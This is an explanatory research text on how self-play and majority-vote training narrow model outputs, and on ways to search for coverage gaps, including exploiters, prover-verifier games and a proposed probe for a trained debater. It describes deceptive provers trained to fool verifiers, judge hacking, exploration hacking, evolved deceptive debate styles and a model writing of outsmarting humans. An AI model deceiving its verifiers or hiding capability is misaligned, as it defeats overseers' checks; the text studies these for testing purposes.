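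Majority voting can narrow a model's answers even when people supply all the problems. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) studied a method that rewards a model for giving its own most common answer to each problem in a fixed set. They asked how strongly training must encourage other answers so that the model doesn't settle on one.

In their simplest case, a model chooses among n answers to one problem. Its reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt would agree, and an exploration term of strength c pulls it towards giving every answer equally often. There are three possible outcomes:

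- Below c = 1/n, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start.
- Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving all answers equally often, which is no use either.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on where it starts.

With ten answers, the two thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28. If one answer already has a probability of 30% and the rest are equally likely, c must exceed 10/9 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.23 to prevent collapse. A smaller c is therefore enough early on, before one answer becomes much more likely than the others.

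Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. It can keep a correct minority answer available, but making that answer the majority requires other evidence about which answer is right.

They tested a bonus for rare answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the bonus, the model was more likely to be right at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to be right on a single attempt. The choice between these two measures is central to a wider dispute about what reinforcement learning adds.

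### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A on 60% of attempts and problem B on 5%. After training, it solves A on 95% of attempts and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
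| pass@1 before training | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| pass@1 after training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| pass@32 before training | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| pass@32 after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average single-attempt score rises by 15 points, even though the model has lost the ability to solve B. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning works largely this way, concentrating on solutions the base model could already find. Others think it also teaches models to solve problems the base model almost never solves.

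The MATH-500 result supports the first view for training on majority votes. Without the bonus, the model was better at pass@1 and worse at pass@32. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a related sign in Absolute Zero, which trains on checked answers. The model's output becomes less varied during training, though more slowly when the proposer is frozen. But this doesn't prove that solutions have disappeared, since output also becomes less varied when a model makes fewer mistakes.

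Training can also narrow a model's choices without self-play. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, to teach an 8-billion-parameter model four versions of tic-tac-toe. A program can solve these games exactly, so the researchers knew every best move. Training on one best move per position made the model more accurate but sharply reduced the variety of its moves, often before it had become accurate. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety. Reasoning before moving reduced variety in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without improving accuracy. Some of the loss of variety in proposer-solver training may therefore come from learning too few of the good answers rather than from the loop itself.

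The best evidence for the second view comes from games. AlphaZero began with random play, and no realistic number of random games would include one at its final level, so reinforcement learning combined with search clearly built a new ability. The evidence for language models is less direct. Absolute Zero trained on code and improved at mathematics. R-Quest trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and raised its coding average from 58.8 to 62.7. This transfer shows that the models learned more than the answers to their training problems. But these scores measure success on single attempts, so they can't show whether the base model would have found the same solutions in a thousand tries.

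Both views can be right about the same training run. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It completes the solution about six times in a million attempts, so its pass@1,000 is 0.6%. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. It has learned no new steps, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. This is also the best argument for self-set problems, because a good proposer can supply the easier problems.

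A high pass@k can also overstate what the base model knows. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A fairer test would use problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as formal proofs, and compare pass@k before and after training, increasing k until the results stop changing much.

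The evidence suggests that training on majority votes concentrates a model's answers, since voting provides no way to recognise a correct minority answer. The results here leave open whether training with checked answers does the same. A higher pass@1 is not evidence of wider exploration in either case.

### Behaviour that no problem tests

A missing type of algebra problem matters little for safety. It is more worrying if training never covers situations where the model cannot do a task, where a task would cause harm, or where the people in charge want the model to stop. Absolute Zero's problems about programs include none of these situations, so neither the proposer's nor the solver's reward depends on how the model behaves in them.

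The R-Quest team found that by the fifth round of R-Zero, nearly three-quarters of the questions that passed its filter were invalid. The solver still earned its reward by giving the majority answer, and nothing rewarded it for pointing out the flaw. This could plausibly teach a model to answer confidently when it should object, though the team measured the questions and the test scores, not confidence in other settings. R-Quest trains its solver to reject bad questions only because its designers noticed that this reward was missing and added it.

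The safety check in Absolute Zero's filter creates another gap. It blocks programs that use certain packages for controlling the computer, which is sensible because the system runs whatever the model writes. But this means the model gets no practice using them carefully. If a developer later gives it access to real files, its behaviour there will depend on its earlier training and on whatever carries over from harmless programs.

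Rewards based on final answers also leave the reasoning unchecked. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally wrote alarming things while solving problems. In one case it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few examples can't show whether the training caused this or whether it would affect what the model does. But Python checks only the answer, so the solver would have earned the same reward for a right answer with or without that sentence.

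More varied problems would not necessarily close these gaps. A proposer could invent thousands of new kinds of programming puzzle without testing whether the solver asks permission before deleting a file. The attacker-defender systems do test one such behaviour, refusing harmful requests, because people built it into the rules. Rewarding a proposer only for difficulty does not encourage it to add tests of other behaviours.

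## How to search for unvisited regions

Developers can look for coverage gaps in several ways. The methods find different things, and each has a blind spot of its own.

| Method | What it finds | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exploiter against a frozen system | Strategies that beat the system | A training run for each attempt | Strategies that the exploiter's own training never reaches |
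| Chosen starting positions | Mistakes in the positions supplied | Finding the positions, then training on them | Anything outside the collection |
| Cross-play between separate runs | Habits that only one run has | Several full training runs | Gaps that all the runs share |
| Quality-diversity search | Good strategies of many types | Large numbers of matches | Types that the categories leave out |
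| Consistency checks | Answers that can't all be right | A few extra queries per test | Mistakes that the system makes consistently |
| Human search | Weaknesses that people can understand and reuse | Skilled people's time | Strategies that nobody thinks of |

### New opponents for a frozen system

Retraining an exploiter against a repaired network can show whether the repair worked. *Early adversarial training*, a web page by the team behind the KataGo attack, reports that a retrained exploiter won 7 of 40 games against a seeded network, even when the network used 100,000 visits per move. The exploiter had moved its ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

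The nearest precedent for testing a debater this way is the prover-verifier game. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a weak verifier network to judge claims made by a stronger prover network. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image was a particular colour, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover saw the whole image and sent the verifier a message. It earned a reward whenever the verifier answered "yes", even if that answer was wrong. The verifier learned to treat the message as coordinates and check that spot.

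The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training by learning to recognise some habit of this prover that gave false claims away, without checking the claims themselves. To test this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways: they trained the prover further, and they used an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept. The verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, rejected none.

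The paper's tables label these figures precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. Its text also calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity makes sense, because a verifier that accepts every true claim, as this one did, can't have a precision of zero.

Anil and colleagues caution that the verifier might still accept false proofs that are hard to find. Their task was also much smaller than debate. A three-by-three plus fits into a 10-by-10 image in only 64 places, while a debater can choose among an enormous number of arguments.

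Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models and school mathematics. One model learned to write either correct solutions or convincing wrong ones, and a smaller verifier learned to tell them apart over several rounds. The wrong solutions took longer to become convincing in later rounds, but this might have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, so they trained separate deceptive provers against the frozen verifiers, with three reward rules.

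After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Against verifiers a thousandth of its size, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks far from complete. But counting the steps to the first successful attack is more informative than recording a pass or fail, because it shows how much training the search needed.

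*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends prover-verifier games to contests between two provers, as in debate. The test can then freeze both the judge and one of the debaters.

### Starting from chosen positions

Self-play can also begin in the middle of a game, at a position that normal play rarely reaches. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an early test on what some consider the hardest Go problem ever composed, from a 1713 collection. Go programs, including KataGo, missed many of its key moves. The developers then trained KataGo for a week with about 70% of its games starting from the problem or variations on it. They did not give it the moves people thought best.

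KataGo learned most of the surprising moves that people had found, including one of the strangest, which it learned only in the last few days of the run. It also proposed three new ones. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo concluded that White should win by 1 or 2. This was a single, informal run, and KataGo still misjudged some variations. Covering this one problem took 28 GPUs a week.

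KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes a later set of networks that drew between 5% and 10% of their training data from games that started at human or other outside positions, including an intricate opening that the program had misjudged. At some positions, training also forced the program to search a promising move that it might have ignored. According to the release note, the new networks may be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise there. A developer who chose networks by their self-play results could therefore reject the one with better coverage.

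*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduced Go-Exploit, which collects its starting positions automatically. It keeps an archive of positions that it has visited or considered while searching, and starts many of its games from them. On a 9-by-9 Go board, four versions of Go-Exploit scored between 64% and 67% against AlphaZero after the same number of learning steps. They also visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game, and predicted results more accurately.

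Go-Exploit's gains may not come only from wider coverage. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so it finished about twice as many per learning step and had more final results to learn from. Its archive is also limited to positions that play or search has already reached. Starting from these gives the program more practice near the edge of what it has explored, while human positions can come from well beyond it.

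### Comparing separate training runs

Cross-play requires several training runs with different random starting points, but no expert positions. Lanctot and colleagues paired agents from different runs in a small laser-tag game. The agents' average reward fell from 30.44 with the partners they had trained with to 20.03 with partners from other runs, a loss of 34%. Two other games, which needed less coordination, showed no such loss.

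*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends cross-play as an easy substitute for tests with people, because agents that can't work with another run of the same method are unlikely to work with a human. But agents that do work with other runs may still work poorly with people. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with one method scored 23.98 out of 25 with their own copies, 17.36 with agents from other runs, and 12.18 with a bot that imitates people.

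An average can also hide disagreements in rare situations. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared five training runs by type of situation. The runs behaved alike in common situations, and every large difference was in a type of situation that made up at most 0.87% of plays. Evaluators therefore need to break cross-play results down by situation.

A good cross-play score is evidence that agents lack habits peculiar to one training run, but they may still share weaknesses. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five driving agents did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, but all five could still mishandle the same unusual driver. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from separate training runs and shared the weakness to circular groups. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) pairs agents from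 different network designs and implementations, with eight runs of each. This wider comparison should expose more differences, but not a flaw that all the agents share.

### Keeping many kinds of strategy

League training can produce many exploiters that all do much the same thing. Quality-diversity search avoids this by sorting strategies into types and keeping the best of each, so an unusual strategy competes only with others of its type.

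In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used a version of this search on debate. They wrote five short instructions for each of seven styles, such as logic, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and deception. Debaters following these instructions argued about stories that the judge could not read. After each tournament, the search dropped the worse half of the instructions in each style and had a language model write variations on the rest. For one deliberately bad style, included as a control, it kept the worse half instead.

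After 20 generations, the evolved strategies in the six serious styles averaged an Elo rating of 544. Strategies that a model wrote from examples, without any selection, averaged 412. This 132-point difference corresponds to winning about 68% of debates. The evolved strategies were also more varied, with an average distance in meaning of 0.366 compared with 0.296.

In the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, logical strategies led until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations, so a shorter search would have ranked the logical strategies first. But more persuasive strategies did not generally make verdicts less accurate. In another run, higher-rated strategies were associated with more accurate verdicts.

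The search changed only the instructions, not the model's weights, so it couldn't find tactics that a model would need training to carry out. The researchers also fixed the seven styles by hand, so a new kind of argument that fitted none of them would have had no protected place in the search.

### Checks without correct answers, and human search

Contradictory answers reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in the superhuman chess program Leela Chess Zero. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, or about 180, doing so changed its rating by more than 0.5, so at least one of the two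 ratings must be badly wrong.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such rare errors. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures with an algorithm that repeatedly modified the positions with the largest contradictions. More search reduced Leela's failures only gradually, with eight times as much search lowering the number to between a third and a seventh of what it had been.

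Passing these checks is weak evidence of correctness. A Go network that misjudges every circular group in the same way will give the same wrong answer when someone rotates the board. Fixing one inconsistency also may not fix others. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The share of pairs whose probabilities were far from adding up to 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large disagreements between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

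People can also search for unvisited regions, and they can often explain what they find. One team beat OpenAI Five ten times this way. People can also learn from trained exploiters, as a Go expert did to beat KataGo. But people search slowly, and GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers did in the same scenarios.

### A probe for a trained debater

Developers could combine these methods to test a debater like the one Kenton and colleagues trained, looking for arguments that cross-play between checkpoints of one run could not reveal. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

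1. Collect questions with known answers, hard enough that the judge often goes wrong alone. Set some aside for the final test.
2. Freeze the trained debater, the judge and the rules, including any word limits.
3. Train new versions of Alice to defend wrong answers against the frozen Bob. Reward them when the judge accepts a wrong answer.
4. Train new versions of Bob to criticise the frozen Alice's solutions. Reward them when the judge rejects a solution, as in ordinary debate training.
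5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from several starting models, such as the model before debate training, another developer's model and a model trained on human arguments. Start some runs with different debating styles, as in quality-diversity search.
6. Freeze the new opponents and let them debate the questions set aside. Record whether each answer is right separately from whether the judge accepts it.

The new Alices test whether Bob and the judge together accept false claims, much as the new provers tested the frozen verifier. Each new Alice should receive the correct answer, so that training can focus on making a wrong one convincing. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also gives its deceptive player the correct answer. Giving Alice the answer makes the test harsher than normal debate, in which she may not know it.

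The new Bobs look for objections that the original Bob never learned to make. Varying their starting models matters because what an opponent learns early influences what it later finds. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page by the KataGo attack team, describes how the separately trained exploiter found its own way to set up a circular attack. The exploiter began by leading its target to build a bamboo joint, a normally strong shape.

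Win rates alone could be misleading. Suppose the frozen Alice answers 100 questions and gets 75 right.

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 70 | 10 | 80% |
| New Bob, first starting model | 70 | 2 | 72% |
| New Bob, second starting model | 62 | 10 | 72% |

Both new Bobs lower Alice's win rate by 8 points. One exposes eight wrong answers that the original Bob let through. The other persuades the judge to reject eight more right answers, which is judge hacking. Someone should also read the successful critiques, since a critic can win with a false objection to an answer that happens to be wrong.

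A weakness may have causes other than lack of practice. Bob may know the refutation but fail to convince the judge, or finding the flaw may take more computation than Bob has. To tell these causes apart, developers could let a copy of Bob practise on some of the failures and then test it on others of the same kind. If a little practice fixes both sets, a coverage gap is the likely explanation, as it was when Zahavy and colleagues' chess program practised on puzzle positions.

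Developers should also test the search itself. They could deliberately train a second debater with a gap, such as a Bob that never questions a certain theorem, and check whether the same search finds it. If the search misses planted gaps, its failure to find natural ones is little evidence that none exist. Finding the planted gaps would be more reassuring, although natural gaps may be harder to find.

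### What 300 clean debates would show

Suppose a new Alice defends a wrong answer in 300 test debates, each on a different question, and the judge never accepts one. If each debate fails independently with probability p, then

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^300

With p = 1%, this is 0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives

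p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If none of the 300 debates contains a failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For large numbers of trials, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 debates without a failure, and lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single failure in the 300 raises the limit from about 1% to 1.6%. With a judge as weak as DeepMind's, several failures are more likely than none, and the results would then show roughly how common they are.

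The trials must be independent. If the 300 debates use only 30 questions, ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the question, there are effectively 30 trials and the limit is about 10%.

The 1% also applies only to the kinds of question in the test and to the opponent that took part. Suppose the debater always fails on one type of question, which makes up one in 10,000 of the questions the test draws from. There is a 97% chance that none of the 300 will be of that type. If such questions later make up 5% of what users ask, the debater will fail on that 5%, even though the probe's calculation was correct.

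Running more debates against the same opponent does not widen the search for opponents. If developers train new Alices from five starting models and none finds a weakness, the result is five failed searches, however many debates each Alice plays. Even if the five were a random sample of possible starting models, up to 45% of such searches could still succeed, by the same formula. The real uncertainty is greater because developers choose the models by hand and most of the models have learned from similar text.

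### When the search finds nothing

As with exploiters in games, a failed search doesn't prove that the debater is robust. The new opponents may have had too little training, missed the same arguments as the original debater, or avoided them through exploration hacking. Developers should therefore set the training budget beforehand and publish it with the result and every failed run. Finding no weakness after 8,000 training steps from five starting models is stronger evidence of robustness than finding none after 500 steps from one.

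Another limitation is that developers need known answers to score verdicts, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can yet answer, and those may lead to different mistakes. Consistency checks can catch some of these mistakes. For example, developers could reword an unanswered question or swap the debaters' names and see whether the verdict changes. A change would reveal a problem, but the verdict could still be wrong if it stays the same.

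Any repair also makes the earlier test result out of date. If developers train the debater on the failures they find, they need new opponents and unused questions for the next test, as with each update to KataGo.
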